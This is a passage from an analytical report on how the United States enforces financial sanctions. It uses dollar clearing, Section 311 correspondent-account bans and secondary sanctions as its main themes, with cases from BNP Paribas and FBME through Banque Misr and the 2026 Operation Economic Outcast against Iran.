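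The switch to an unrelated bank followed advice from an American law firm. The firm warned that US sanctions applied to dollar payments cleared in the United States, but suggested that BNP itself might escape penalties if none of its American staff or branches took part. This may explain why some employees later claimed they had thought the business was safe. But according to OFAC's settlement with the bank, BNP's own procedures had stated since June 2003 that US embargoes covered "any transaction in US Dollar".

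Compliance staff also objected. In August 2005 one of them warned that nine Arab banks with accounts at BNP's Geneva office were using them only to clear dollars for Sudanese banks. At a meeting the next month, a senior executive from Paris dismissed the concerns and asked that nobody take minutes. By the summer of 2006 further legal advice had made clear that using another American bank would not protect BNP. BNP continued for almost another year and stopped only after OFAC intervened in May 2007.

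BNP's Cuban business came to $1.75 billion. In 2006, after American banks blocked some Cuban payments, BNP removed the references to Cuba and sent the money again as a lump sum. The Iranian payments came to about $690 million, mostly for a company registered in Dubai but controlled from Tehran. They continued until November 2012, more than two years after prosecutors approached BNP and it promised to cooperate.

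The penalty was $8.97 billion, consisting of an $8.83 billion forfeiture and a $140 million fine. The forfeiture equaled the entire sum BNP had illegally moved, which must have been many times its profit on those transactions. For Sudan, prosecutors counted only the $6.4 billion that BNP processed from July 2006, when it could no longer claim to have misunderstood the law. New York State's bank regulator put the total for all the transactions at issue at $190 billion. Export Law Blog pointed out that most of this was Iranian, and that until November 2008 American banks could legally clear many Iranian payments between foreign banks.

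### Why the limit on clearing mattered

BNP could afford the financial penalty. ACPR (2014), the French banking supervisor, found the group's solvency solid, and BNP Paribas (2014) intended to pay the same dividend as the year before. But the New York regulator had also suspended part of the bank's dollar clearing for a year from 1 January 2015. This was the first such suspension for a global bank, according to IBTimes UK's *BNP Paribas Faces One Year Ban on US Dollar Clearing*. The regulator, which licensed BNP's New York branch, had proposed the suspension as one condition for letting the bank keep that licence.

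A fine is a one-off cost that a bank can set against years of profit from a target. If the bank lost access to dollars, it would also lose its other customers. During the negotiations, PYMNTS quoted one person familiar with the business as saying, "A client wants to have a bank that can clear." An exporter that needs to receive dollars every week cannot wait out a suspension, and once it has moved to another bank, it may never return. In terms of the inequality *p*A > π, the suspension took away part of A, the value of access, and showed that the regulator was willing to take more.

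The suspension was mild. For one year, it mainly restricted BNP's oil, gas and commodity finance business in certain locations, and that business could still clear dollars through another bank. Newsweek reported that the regulator had tried to stop BNP from evading the ban by moving clients to its affiliates or to other cities. BNP expected "no material impact" on the clients concerned, though it had good reason to play down the damage. A one-year restriction on one business line is weak evidence of what a full ban would do to a large bank.

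The settlement's compliance terms may have mattered more in the long run. BNP had to set up an office in the United States with authority over US sanctions compliance at all its offices worldwide. The Federal Reserve (2014) imposed this requirement jointly with ACPR, BNP's home supervisor. BNP also agreed to have its New York branch ultimately process and control all of the group's dollar flows. These changes allowed American regulators to supervise from New York the kind of decisions that staff in Geneva had previously hidden from them.

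In August 2026, BNP was still in court over Sudan, appealing against a US judgment for Sudanese plaintiffs. BNP Paribas (2026) maintained that Swiss and European law had permitted the transactions, and said its supporters included the Swiss and American governments. ECCHR, a human rights organisation, backed the plaintiffs. BNP expects the outcome to depend on Swiss law, so the appeal is unlikely to settle how far US sanctions reach.

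### How much enforcement depends on clearing

BNP might have been an extreme case, and a few famous settlements can't show how much the United States relies on dollar clearing. The legal scholars Abely and Anderson (2026) tried to measure this in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. They collected every enforcement action that OFAC published from 20 January 2017 to 20 January 2025, spanning the first Trump administration and the Biden administration. For each action, they recorded the penalty and every connection with the United States that the documents described.

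| Basis for US jurisdiction | Actions | Share of actions | Penalties | Share of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar clearing alone | 18 | 14% | $1.2 billion | 39% |
| Dollar clearing and other grounds | 8 | 6% | $675 million | 21% |
| Other grounds only | 101 | 80% | $1.2 billion | 40% |

About 20% of the 127 actions account for 60% of the penalties. Their share of the penalties rises to about 87% if we exclude Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange that settled for $969 million. OFAC didn't need dollar clearing in that case because Binance had dealt with customers in the United States.

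Two cases make up around 60% of the dollar-clearing penalties, though, so a fair comparison should exclude them as well as Binance. Standard Chartered, a British bank, paid about $650 million. British American Tobacco agreed to pay $508.6 million over sales to North Korea (OFAC, 2023). Without all three cases, dollar clearing would still account for roughly 70% of the remaining penalties, so the finding does not depend on a few very large cases.

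The classification depends on what OFAC chose to publish, and some cases are debatable. Abely and Anderson put Godfrey Phillips in the group that rests on clearing alone, although one of its payments went to a branch of an American bank. They found that dollar-clearing cases made up almost 90% of the reported value of the transactions, but they consider this figure unreliable because the value was missing for 20 actions, none of which involved dollar clearing.

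The paper appeared on 15 May 2026 and noted that none of the first fifteen actions under Trump's second administration had relied on dollar clearing alone. Three days later, OFAC announced a $275 million settlement with Adani Enterprises, an Indian conglomerate that had bought Iranian gas from a trader in Dubai. The only American connection OFAC (2026) described was that Adani had "caused" US financial institutions to process 32 dollar payments worth $192 million.

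Adani had checked the trader and the ships against the sanctions list, and the papers listed the gas as Omani or Iraqi. But the price was suspiciously low, and the first cargo was a type of refrigerated gas that the Omani port named on the certificate was not equipped to export. OFAC treated Adani's failure to investigate as reckless. Of the 35 Iranian cargoes the company bought, three, for which payment either never went through or was entirely in UAE dirhams, did not count as violations.

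### Whether it is legal

Few people dispute that the United States can forbid its own banks to clear payments for tobacco sold to North Korea. People disagree about whether it can also penalise the Indian company that sold the tobacco.

No general treaty settles this, so the answer depends on customary international law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. It recognises six main grounds on which a state may regulate conduct:

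- the conduct takes place on its territory;
- the conduct has effects there;
- its nationals are responsible;
- its nationals are harmed;
- the conduct threatens its fundamental security interests;
- the conduct is one of a few crimes that every state may punish.

Other connections may be enough too, provided that they are genuine or, on another view, that it is reasonable to regulate.

The US government bases its claim to jurisdiction on territory. It argues that a bank in New York performs a real service there, and that whoever initiates the payment causes the bank to perform it. On this view the penalties are primary rather than secondary sanctions, because primary sanctions bind persons, property and conduct under US jurisdiction.

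The legal scholar William Dodge, whose work Abely and Anderson discuss, thinks effects on US territory are the most promising ground for jurisdiction, but doubts that "merely clearing a transaction between foreign nationals" has a substantial effect there. Patrick Terry, another legal scholar they discuss, argues that clearing is too small a part of the deal to connect the deal to US territory.

The US claim to jurisdiction depends largely on how one describes the conduct. If Godfrey Phillips's offence was selling tobacco to North Korea, it happened in Asia and the clearing was incidental. If the offence was using an American bank for a forbidden purpose, it happened partly in the United States. The second description fits BNP better than Adani. BNP deceived banks in New York thousands of times, and most legal systems would let a state punish people who deceive its banks from abroad. Adani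 paid invoices that it should have questioned, which gives the United States a weaker claim, so a court could plausibly accept jurisdiction over BNP and reject it over Adani.

Dodge also doubts that the president has the power under American law to impose penalties based on clearing if they break international law. Congress may override international law, but courts try to read its statutes as consistent with international law where they can. IEEPA covers only persons and property under US jurisdiction, and Congress has not expressly told the president to go further. The government can reply that Section 1705 forbids causing a violation and contains no territorial limit. It is unclear which reading would win, because companies almost always settle, and the case that Rusaviainvest, the Moscow aircraft-parts dealer, lost was about money that American banks had frozen, not a penalty on a foreigner.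 Abely and Anderson take no position on who is right.

If the critics won, OFAC could no longer penalise a foreign company merely for causing an American bank to clear a payment. Penalties like the $1.2 billion in the clearing-only group would be most at risk, and sanctions on Burma, Libya, terrorism and nuclear proliferation would lose a large part of their enforcement. But American banks would still have to block forbidden payments. The Treasury could still put foreign companies on its sanctions list, bar foreign banks from accounts in the United States or threaten secondary sanctions. And if the ruling rested on IEEPA alone, Congress could pass a clearer law.

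The advice BNP received in 2004 described much the same situation, and the bank kept sending payments that American banks couldn't recognise. But it continued for almost a year after its lawyers changed their minds, so even a clear threat of penalties did not stop it immediately.

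## Closing a foreign bank's accounts at US banks

BNP Paribas made forbidden payments through American banks for years by hiding the names those banks were looking for. Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act lets the Treasury bar American banks from keeping a correspondent account for a foreign bank, so they need to recognise only that bank's name, not each forbidden payment. A foreign bank that has no correspondent account in the United States, and can't use another bank's, can't make most dollar payments for any customer, including law-abiding ones.

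The Treasury has delegated this power to its anti-money-laundering bureau, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). On 28 August 2026 FinCEN proposed using it against the five United Arab Emirates branches of Banque Misr, a state-owned Egyptian bank. FinCEN suspected the branches of giving Iranian front companies access to dollars. The proposal was part of Operation Economic Outcast, an American campaign against Iran's finances.

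### From a finding to a ban

FinCEN starts by finding "reasonable grounds" for concluding that a bank is "of primary money laundering concern", which requires neither a conviction nor a judge's approval. It can make the same finding about a whole country, a type of account or a class of transactions. Cooley's *FinCEN's NPRM Signals an Expanded Use of Section 311* describes a proposal aimed at transactions involving ten Mexican gambling establishments.

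The Treasury must consult the State Department and the Attorney General before it makes a finding. It must also consider any relevant information on how much money laundering goes through the bank, how much legitimate business the bank does, and whether the proposed action would guard against financial crime. It must then consult more agencies, including the Federal Reserve, about what action to take, and consider whether other countries have acted, whether the measure would put American banks at a significant disadvantage, how badly it would disrupt payments and legitimate business, and how it would affect national security and foreign policy. Once FinCEN has considered these factors, it can impose a ban even if the ban hurts honest customers, because the law doesn't specify how much weight each factor should get.

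It can choose from five "special measures":

1. US financial institutions keep records of certain transactions and report on them.
2. They find out who really owns accounts that foreigners hold in the United States.
3. They identify the foreign bank's customers who can use a payable-through account, a correspondent account that those customers can draw on directly.
4. They identify the customers whose payments go through an ordinary correspondent account.
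5. They close the foreign bank's correspondent accounts and open no new ones, or keep them open only on conditions.

The first four measures give the Treasury information but leave the account open, so only the fifth can cut off access. The Treasury can impose the first four by temporary order but needs a regulation for the fifth, so FinCEN normally publishes a proposal and invites comments before it bans a bank.

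In its *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Banque Misr UAE* (2026), FinCEN rejected the four information measures because front companies would supply names that hid the real owners. It also said it already knew about the threat from the branches' customers. Both points are reasonable, but its argument against conditions is less convincing. FinCEN concluded that no condition would work, partly because the branches had poor controls against money laundering, but it did not discuss any particular condition, such as a cap on the size of payments or an exception for workers' remittances.

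FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding MBaer Merchant Bank AG* (2026), published six months earlier, rejected the alternatives to a full ban in nearly the same words. MBaer was a Swiss bank with one office and about an eighth of the assets of Banque Misr's UAE branches. The repetition suggests FinCEN now treats a full ban as the normal choice and mentions the alternatives only because it has to.

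### How the ban spreads to other banks

The branches had direct accounts at three US financial institutions. If those institutions closed the accounts and nothing else happened, the branches could open a dollar account at another bank in Dubai and send payments through that bank's account in New York. MBaer already reached the US financial system through at least one account that belonged to another foreign bank, as well as one of its own.

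The proposed rule therefore requires American banks to watch their other foreign customers. Suppose an invented Dubai bank, Creek Bank, has an account at a New York bank and also provides services to Banque Misr's UAE branches. If the New York bank knows or has reason to believe this, it must warn Creek Bank not to let the branches use the account. It must also screen payments for the branches' name. If it finds that Creek Bank has let the branches use the account, it must investigate, stop the access and, where necessary, close the account.

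The rule formally binds only US financial institutions, but Creek Bank would risk all its dollar business by serving one customer. It might even refuse to do business with the branches in dirhams, although the rule allows such business, because refusing everything is easier than checking each payment.

This is cheap for the enforcer. FinCEN expected about 128 American institutions to spend eight hours each on compliance in the first year, and put the total cost at $130,079, or roughly $1,000 per institution. That figure covers the institutions' record-keeping and warnings, but not whatever the rule would cost Creek Bank and the branches' customers.

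The screening has a gap. A New York bank has to catch a payment order that names the branches "on its face" or that its normal filters can otherwise detect, but it doesn't have to get Creek Bank to promise to comply. BNP's trick of sending money through "satellite banks" could therefore still work if Creek Bank were willing to leave out the branches' name. Its willingness depends largely on how afraid it is of losing its own account.

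### The evidence against Banque Misr's branches

FinCEN identified 103 companies as suspected fronts for Iran's "shadow banking" networks, which sell oil and move the proceeds under other names. Between January 2024 and June 2026, these companies moved about $1.8 billion through accounts at the branches, which had about $6 billion in assets. FinCEN called the amount concerningly high for a bank of that size.

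The $1.8 billion and $6 billion figures aren't enough to calculate what share of the branches' payments was suspicious. The first is a flow over thirty months, while the second is what the branches owned on one day, and a bank can handle payments worth many times its assets in a year.

The suspicious flow had also slowed by about 40%, from $71 million a month over the first eighteen months ($1.28 billion in total) to $43 million a month over the last twelve (about $520 million). The slowdown might mean only that some customers had moved to another bank or that FinCEN had not yet recognised the newest front companies.

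FinCEN named three of the 103 companies. The branches processed over $32 million for Alpa Trading in 2024 and 2025, over $29 million for Naba Alzaki Raw Materials Trading between March and July 2025, and a single payment of just over $1 million for Midas Oil Trading. These payments total about 3% of the $1.8 billion. OFAC put Naba Alzaki on its sanctions list only in July 2026, a year after the payments FinCEN cited, so a check against the list would not have stopped those payments. The branches may have missed other warning signs, but FinCEN did not publicly explain what was wrong with their controls.

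It made a more detailed case against MBaer. There FinCEN alleged that the bank had hidden data about its Russian clients and that at least two employees had probably managed trusts and front companies tied to a sanctions evasion scheme. It identified at least $100 million in illicit transactions since 2019. This is a much smaller sum than in the Egyptian case, but it comes with a stronger claim that the bank's own people took part. (FinCEN relied partly on press reports and partly on information it did not release, so outsiders can't easily check that claim either.)

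FinCEN admitted that it did not have full insight into the branches' legitimate business. It assumed there was some but did not estimate how much, and judged that this business did not outweigh the risk. It also noted that the branches could still work in other currencies as long as no US financial institution was involved, though that would not help an importer in Sharjah whose supplier insists on dollars.

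FinCEN limited the damage by leaving out Banque Misr's head office and its operations in every other country. It did the same on 2 December 2026, when it proposed a ban on only the UAE branches of Pakistan's United Bank Limited. The Treasury estimated that those branches had processed over $775 million since January 2024 for companies potentially linked to Iran, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Cutting UAE Branches of Pakistan's United Bank Limited* (2026). This time OFAC also sanctioned a client relationship manager, whom the Treasury accused of using fraudulent documents to get Iranian networks past the bank's checks.

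The rule against Banque Misr's branches does not appear to be final. The comment period closed at the start of October, and in mid-November *Egypt-UAE Banking Ties Tested by US Sanctions Threat* (Njiraini, 2026) still described the American action as a threat.

### Damage before the rule

By then Banque Misr had agreed to give up the branches. The UAE central bank ordered an urgent examination within about a day of the proposal, as CNA's *Egypt's Banque Misr reviews US Iran sanctions notice* (2026) reported. The Egyptian and UAE central banks then tried to calm customers with a joint statement that the branches were operating as usual. On 22 September, 25 days after the proposal and before comments had closed, Banque Misr announced a preliminary agreement to transfer the branches to the National Bank of Egypt. *Banque Misr's UAE branches are set to move* (Ata, 2026) reported that the two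 banks presented this as a reorganisation of their overseas business.

Njiraini links the sale to the American threat. Samriddhi Vij, a researcher whom Njiraini interviewed, thought it could also have been a commercial decision to consolidate. Given the timing, the threat is more likely to have been the main cause, though both explanations could be partly right.

It is less clear what Washington gained, because the sale could be a real clean-up or mostly a change of name. The Egyptian government owns both the buyer and the seller, and the suspected front companies could in principle remain customers. FinCEN's draft rule also defines its target as Banque Misr's UAE offices, so if the branches change hands, the rule may no longer apply to anything. FinCEN would then have to redraft it or make a new finding about the new owner.

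In September 2005 the Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a small family-owned bank in Macau, of helping North Korea launder money, and proposed barring US banks from holding accounts for it. Depositors withdrew about a third of their money within days. Before the end of the month the Macau authorities had taken over the bank, and they froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts. Other banks in Asia, which the Treasury had not named, also began turning away North Korean customers. FinCEN did not issue the final rule until March 2007, eighteen months after the proposal.

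ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks, failed even faster. FinCEN proposed a ban on 13 February 2018, accusing the bank of making money laundering a pillar of its business. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and ABLV struggled to get dollars to pay them. On 23 February, ten days after the proposal and before any ban had taken effect, the European Central Bank declared that ABLV was failing or likely to fail. Latvian police had also detained the country's central bank governor during those ten days in a separate bribery case, which probably weakened confidence further.

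MBaer was much smaller than ABLV, with assets of about $717 million in mid-2023, and was less able to absorb a shock. But the American proposal added to pressure it already faced at home, where the Swiss financial regulator had opened enforcement proceedings against it in 2024. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of the American proposal from that of the Swiss proceedings.

A proposal alone can do so much harm because a bank that holds dollar deposits relies on its correspondents to pay out dollars. Once FinCEN publishes a proposal, each depositor has to guess whether the correspondents will stay. Depositors who wait may not be paid, so it makes sense to withdraw early even if the accusation is false. The correspondents also have reason to leave, since they earn little from any one foreign bank and don't want to explain to a regulator why they kept it.

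The Treasury can encourage foreign banks to pull back before a rule is final. On the day of the Banque Misr proposal, it warned in *Iran's Access to UAE Banks Targeted Under Operation Economic Outcast* that financial institutions worldwide "face heightened sanctions risk due to their exposure to Banque Misr UAE". Foreign banks therefore had a reason to reduce their dealings with Banque Misr UAE immediately, whatever happened to the rule.

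We can't infer from these cases how often an announcement is enough. They are well known because the banks suffered badly, and the Treasury has mostly chosen banks too small for their loss to disrupt world payments. FinCEN made this part of its argument in the MBaer notice, noting that the bank held about 0.015% of Swiss banking assets. A state can also slow the damage by supporting its bank, as Egypt probably did for Banque Misr. On the six conditions, an announcement does very well on speed, and on recognising the target, because the target is a bank with a public name. It does less well if the real targets are the bank's customers, who can move their money to another bank.

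The effects of an announcement are also hard to reverse. In 2007 the US government agreed to let North Korea recover its $25 million from Banco Delta Asia as part of nuclear negotiations. But banks had learned to avoid anything connected with the case, and for months no commercial bank would transfer the money, even though the US government wanted it moved and the banks had an official assurance. In June it went through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank to a Russian commercial bank.

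### Banks that drop whole countries

The main drawback of this method is that it harms banks and customers that no government has accused of anything. Suppose a New York bank earns $60,000 a year from a small island bank's account and spends $50,000 a year on compliance checks for it. If tougher enforcement adds $20,000 a year to the cost of those checks, the account loses $10,000 a year. The New York bank may close it without suspecting the island bank of any crime. It may also leave the region altogether because studying each bank there costs too much. Bankers and regulators call this "de-risking".

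In a 2015 World Bank survey, about half of the banking authorities that replied and three quarters of the large international banks reported a decline in correspondent relationships. The Caribbean seemed to be the worst affected region. Those hit hardest may be more likely to answer such surveys, but payment records also show a decline.

Using SWIFT data, Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar of the Bank for International Settlements found in 2020 that the number of active correspondent banks had fallen by about 20% between 2011 and 2018. They counted banks separately for each pair of countries, so a bank that stopped serving one country counts as a loss there even if it still serves others. The value of payments grew over the same period, so the network was carrying more money through fewer banks. This helps large users but leaves small countries with less choice. It may also strengthen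 the chokepoint, because each correspondent has fewer substitutes.

The losses were heavier in countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit finance, as one would expect if banks were responding to the risk of punishment. To some extent, enforcers want this. But a correspondent can learn little about a particular bank from its country's average, and a careful bank in a badly governed country can lose its account along with the careless ones.

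Lea Borchert, Ralph De Haas, Karolin Kirschenmann and Alison Schultz studied firms in emerging Europe whose banks had lost correspondents because of stricter enforcement against financial crime. The firms exported less afterwards, and some stopped exporting. Selling more at home made up only part of the loss, so the firms' total sales and employment fell. This is better evidence of harm than the falling number of correspondent relationships, because the researchers compared firms whose banks had been cut off with firms whose banks had not. The study covers only one region, however, and firms might fare worse in a country where no other correspondent will serve their banks.

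The decline has other causes besides enforcement. Banks have merged, large ones have closed unprofitable lines of business, and stricter capital rules since the 2008 crisis have made some accounts more expensive to keep. The Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking concluded that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions. That is probably right, but enforcement affects profitability, so the enforcers still bear some responsibility. The island bank's account, for example, became unprofitable because the checks became more expensive.

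Section 311 itself probably accounts for only a small part of the 20%. FinCEN names few banks under it, whereas every correspondent has to consider sanctions penalties and ordinary money laundering rules every day. Section 311 more likely contributes through examples such as ABLV, which shows bank directors how quickly a bank can fail once FinCEN names it.

### Challenging a finding

A bank that thinks FinCEN has made a mistake can comment on the proposed rule and sue in an American court once the rule is final. Both are slow compared with a run on deposits. The bank also may not know what evidence it has to answer. FinCEN based its finding about Banque Misr's branches on "public and non-public information", and the law allows the government to show classified evidence to a judge without showing it to the bank.

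FBME, a bank registered in Tanzania that did most of its business in Cyprus, tested how much protection US courts give foreign banks. FinCEN announced its finding against FBME in July 2014, and within days the Cypriot central bank had taken control of the branch there. FinCEN issued a final rule a year later, and FBME sued. In August 2015 a federal judge in Washington blocked the rule just before it was due to take effect. The judge thought FinCEN had probably failed to give FBME enough of the unclassified evidence and had not properly considered milder options, such as conditions on its accounts.

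FinCEN tried again with *Imposition of Special Measure Against FBME Bank Ltd* (2016). The judge sent this version back too, because FinCEN had not properly answered the bank's criticism of how the agency used banks' reports of suspicious transactions. FinCEN then gave a fuller explanation, and the judge upheld the ban in April 2017.

The court made FinCEN disclose more and explain itself better, and its rulings may be one reason why the 2026 notices contain a passage on alternatives. But it reviewed whether FinCEN had followed a fair procedure and reasoned adequately from its evidence, and did not hold a trial on whether FBME had laundered money. The last ruling came nearly three years after the finding. Cyprus had revoked the branch's licence in December 2015, and Tanzania shut down the rest of the bank in May 2017.

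## Secondary sanctions: threats over dealings with no US connection

FBME could deny that it had laundered money, but the United States can impose secondary sanctions on a bank without accusing it of breaking any law. Suppose a bank in Istanbul pays an Iranian company in Turkish lira on behalf of a customer in Ankara. No dollars move, no American takes part, and no US prohibition covers the payment. Washington can still announce that foreign banks making such payments risk losing their accounts in New York, and then close the accounts of a bank that continues to make them.

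The threat therefore covers payments that enforcement through dollar clearing misses, such as Adani's payment in UAE dirhams for Iranian gas.

### From a finding to a listing

The Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act of 2010 (CISADA) was the first law to use this threat against banks on a large scale. It covers foreign banks that knowingly handle significant business for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, or for Iranian banks that Washington has blocked over terrorism or weapons programmes. A bank acts "knowingly" if it knew or should have known about the business. "Significant" has no fixed threshold, so a bank can't be sure that a small payment is safe.

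According to OFAC, the Treasury first finds that a bank has knowingly engaged in one of the listed activities. If it decides to impose strict conditions on the bank's American accounts, it sets them out in an order or regulation published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. If it decides to ban the accounts, it adds the bank to a public register called the CAPTA List, and American banks then have ten days to close the accounts. The Treasury doesn't have to publish a proposal and wait for comments, as it does for a ban under Section 311.

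Under many later programmes the Treasury can instead put the bank on its main sanctions list. This freezes the bank's assets in the United States and forbids Americans to deal with it, so the bank can lose its software suppliers and card networks as well as its dollar accounts.

Treasury officials spent two years explaining CISADA to foreign banks before penalising any. In July 2012 they barred Elaf Islamic Bank in Iraq and Bank of Kunlun in China. Elaf cut back its Iranian business, and the Treasury lifted the ban about ten months later. Under a second law, passed at the end of 2011, banks that handled oil payments through Iran's central bank also risked penalties, unless their countries were significantly reducing their purchases of Iranian oil.

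Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. The European Union's July 2012 ban on Iranian oil accounts for part of the drop, since it had been buying around 600,000 barrels a day. Most of the rest came from buyers in Asia, whose own laws did not require them to buy less, so the American threat to banks probably had a large effect there.

### Russia's trading partners

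On 22 December 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14114, which threatened foreign banks with sanctions if they handled significant transactions for Russia's military-industrial base. Solomakhina, Kaniecki and colleagues (2024) explain in *Impact of Recent U.S. Secondary Sanctions Authority Targeting Foreign Financial Institutions* that the Treasury could penalise a bank that handled such transactions unknowingly, even if it had made reasonable checks. The goods involved included machine tools, bearings and materials for making semiconductors. Many of these also have civilian uses, so a bank financing a shipment of bearings can't easily tell whether they are meant for civilian or military equipment.

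OFAC advised banks to review their customers, send questionnaires to exporters of the listed goods and get written statements from customers that they did not supply Russia's military. These checks could lower the risk of a penalty but not remove it, so refusing all Russian business was simpler for a bank that had little of it.

In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of Russia's military-industrial base to include everyone blocked under its main Russia sanctions order. According to the Treasury text reproduced by WTTL, this included VTB and Sberbank, two of the largest Russian banks. A foreign bank now risked sanctions for handling a payment for ordinary goods, such as shoes, if the money went through Sberbank.

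Banks reacted quickly to the December order. By February 2024, Solomakhina and colleagues were citing reports that banks in Türkiye, China, the UAE and Central Asia were delaying or refusing Russian payments. Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank, a regional Chinese lender popular with Russian importers, stopped its Russian settlements altogether. Nozawa writes in *Legal Brief* that the caution also spread to India, where a Russian diplomat complained in October 2024 that banks had become wary. The Treasury did not have to punish many banks to get this result. It acted against Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan, the foreign lender Nozawa names as an example, only in January 2025, about thirteen months after the order.

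Trade figures better show how long the effect lasted. Türkiye's exports to Russia were about a third lower in early 2024 than a year before. They did not recover fully, and totalled about $8.6 billion for the year, down around 21% from $10.9 billion in 2023. The banks were not the only cause, because the Turkish government was also tightening its controls on exports of sensitive goods under American pressure.

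The overall drop in China's exports to Russia was temporary. In March 2024 they were about 16% lower than a year earlier, the first year-on-year fall since mid-2022, but the total for 2024 was about $115 billion, some 4% more than in 2023. Importers had found other banks and payment routes, though these were usually slower and more expensive. Exports fell again in 2025, to about $103 billion, but Russians were buying far fewer Chinese cars by then, which is a more obvious explanation than the order issued two years earlier.

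The effect on the goods Washington cared about most may have lasted longer than the effect on the total. Nathaniel Sher of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that China's exports to Russia of "high priority" items, which are useful for making weapons, peaked at over $600 million in December 2023 and then fell to about $300 million a month. December was an unusually high month, so the comparison exaggerates the decline. It is also unclear how much of the trade moved to Central Asia or Hong Kong instead of stopping.

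The public evidence on the UAE is mostly reports of delayed payments, which show that banks became more careful but not how much trade Russia lost. Overall, the order seems to have raised the cost of Russia's trade for a long time and reduced its volume for a few months, with Türkiye as a partial exception.

### Operation Economic Outcast

The United States made a much more aggressive threat over Iran in 2026. It had attacked Iran in February and begun a naval blockade of its ports in April. On 24 August the Treasury launched Operation Economic Outcast. It announced in *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* that every country would get a timeline for shutting down the Iranian activity Washington had identified, and warned that "if they fail to act, Treasury will act."

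That day the Treasury added five sectors of the Iranian economy to those that can trigger secondary sanctions: digital assets, technology, gold, aviation and shipping. OFAC could now sanction a foreign company just for operating in one of these sectors, without connecting it to any other sanctionable activity. But OFAC could already punish foreigners for many dealings in these sectors, so Orrick's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) treats the change mainly as a signal about whom the Treasury intended to pursue.

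The Treasury also suspended licences that had allowed personal remittances to Iran and some academic and sporting exchanges. Debevoise's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) argues that none of these had given the Iranian government meaningful support, and that the suspensions hurt ordinary Iranians. The law firm found "only limited new sanctions" in the first week and saw the campaign as mostly diplomatic pressure backed by threats.

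Penalties on banks soon followed, beginning with the proposed ban on Banque Misr's UAE branches. On 4 September OFAC put Golden Global Bank, a small Turkish investment bank, on its main sanctions list. VOA's *Severing Iran's Financial Lifelines in Turkiye* (2026), an editorial from the US government's broadcaster, accused the bank of handling tens of millions of dollars for the IRGC's foreign operations arm and offering correspondent accounts to Iranian banks. The Turkish authorities then took control of the bank.

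On 14 September OFAC listed VTB, Russia's second-largest bank, for opening offices in Iran and building a system for settling trade in rials and roubles. VTB had been under US blocking sanctions since February 2022, so it had already lost its access to dollars. The Jerusalem Post's *US Treasury sanctions Russia's VTB bank, accuses it of Iran deals* reported that the new listing was meant to increase the risk for foreign banks that still dealt with VTB. That risk was not entirely new, because the June 2024 change had already exposed those banks to sanctions. The listing gave the Treasury another legal ground for sanctioning them, which would remain if Washington relaxed its Russia sanctions.

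A month later the Treasury listed Iraq's International Development Bank, which it accused of supplying Iran with dollars. According to Newsroom America's *Treasury's Operation Economic Outcast Targets Iran's Shadow Banking Networks, Iraqi Bank* (2026), Iranian companies had originally set up the bank for that purpose. On the same day, the State Department listed a Cuban bank, formally for operating in Cuba's financial sector. The Treasury said the Cuban bank had served an Iranian bank since at least 2022.

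Between these actions, on 5 October, OFAC told foreign banks still dealing with sanctioned Iranian banks that it could target them "at any time without advance notification". Geo News' *Foreign banks doing business with Iran face US sanctions without warning* (2026) reported that the Treasury urged the banks to end these relationships immediately. A bank that can't count on a warning has to decide in advance whether a profitable customer is worth the risk, rather than keep the customer until a warning letter arrives.

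### Effects after 100 days

On 2 December the Treasury declared the campaign a success, saying that 100 days of pressure had halted Iran's oil trade and cut the country off from the networks it used to move money. Newsroom America's *Treasury Marks 100 Days of 'Operation Economic Outcast'* (2026) reports that, by the Treasury's figures, there were more than 280 new targets and the rial fell by over 60% in less than a year, to about 3 million per dollar.

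These figures don't isolate the effect of the sanctions. Shalal (2026), in *US Treasury says its moves to isolate Iran's economy are working*, notes that the blockade began in April, four months before the operation. Andrew Peek of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said when the operation began in August that Iran had already stopped exporting oil by ship. So threats to banks can't have been the main reason the tankers stopped. The war, the blockade and the sanctions also all put pressure on the rial, and much of its fall may have come before August.

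Foreign governments' treatment of Iranian banks is better evidence. Türkiye revoked Bank Mellat's licence in September, and Lebanon revoked Bank Saderat's in October. The UAE only restricted Bank Melli's branches, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had demanded that every branch of the bank close. Washington had asked for such action and set deadlines. Some of these governments had their own quarrels with Iran, but the timing suggests that the threat contributed to their decisions.

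The UAE had a reason to stop short of full compliance. Nate Swanson, another Atlantic Council expert, pointed out that Iran might attack it for cooperating, while the United States might sanction it for refusing. So an intermediary's home government may have to weigh American penalties against the risk of military attack, a risk left out of the usual comparison of profits and dollar access.

None of this shows that Iran has changed its conduct. In early December its foreign ministry called the measures a "crime against humanity", food prices were rising sharply, and the US Treasury was preparing more sanctions.

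### Banks too large to cut off

The banks that lost access could do little to hurt the United States in return. Golden Global was small, VTB was already cut off, and the Iraqi bank's closure would barely affect world payments. China, however, was Iran's most important customer, and its refineries had been taking nearly 90% of Iran's oil, according to Fried, Nikoladze and colleagues (2026), in *Experts react*. China also has the world's four largest banks by assets. Cutting off the largest, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, would disrupt payments for thousands of companies, including American ones.

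The US government has misjudged this kind of damage before, with a company that was easier to replace than a large bank would be. In April 2018 it put the Russian aluminium producer Rusal on its sanctions list, and within two weeks the world price of aluminium had risen by about 30%. The Treasury repeatedly extended the deadline for Rusal's customers to stop dealing with it, and removed the company from the list in January 2019, after its owner had reduced his stake.

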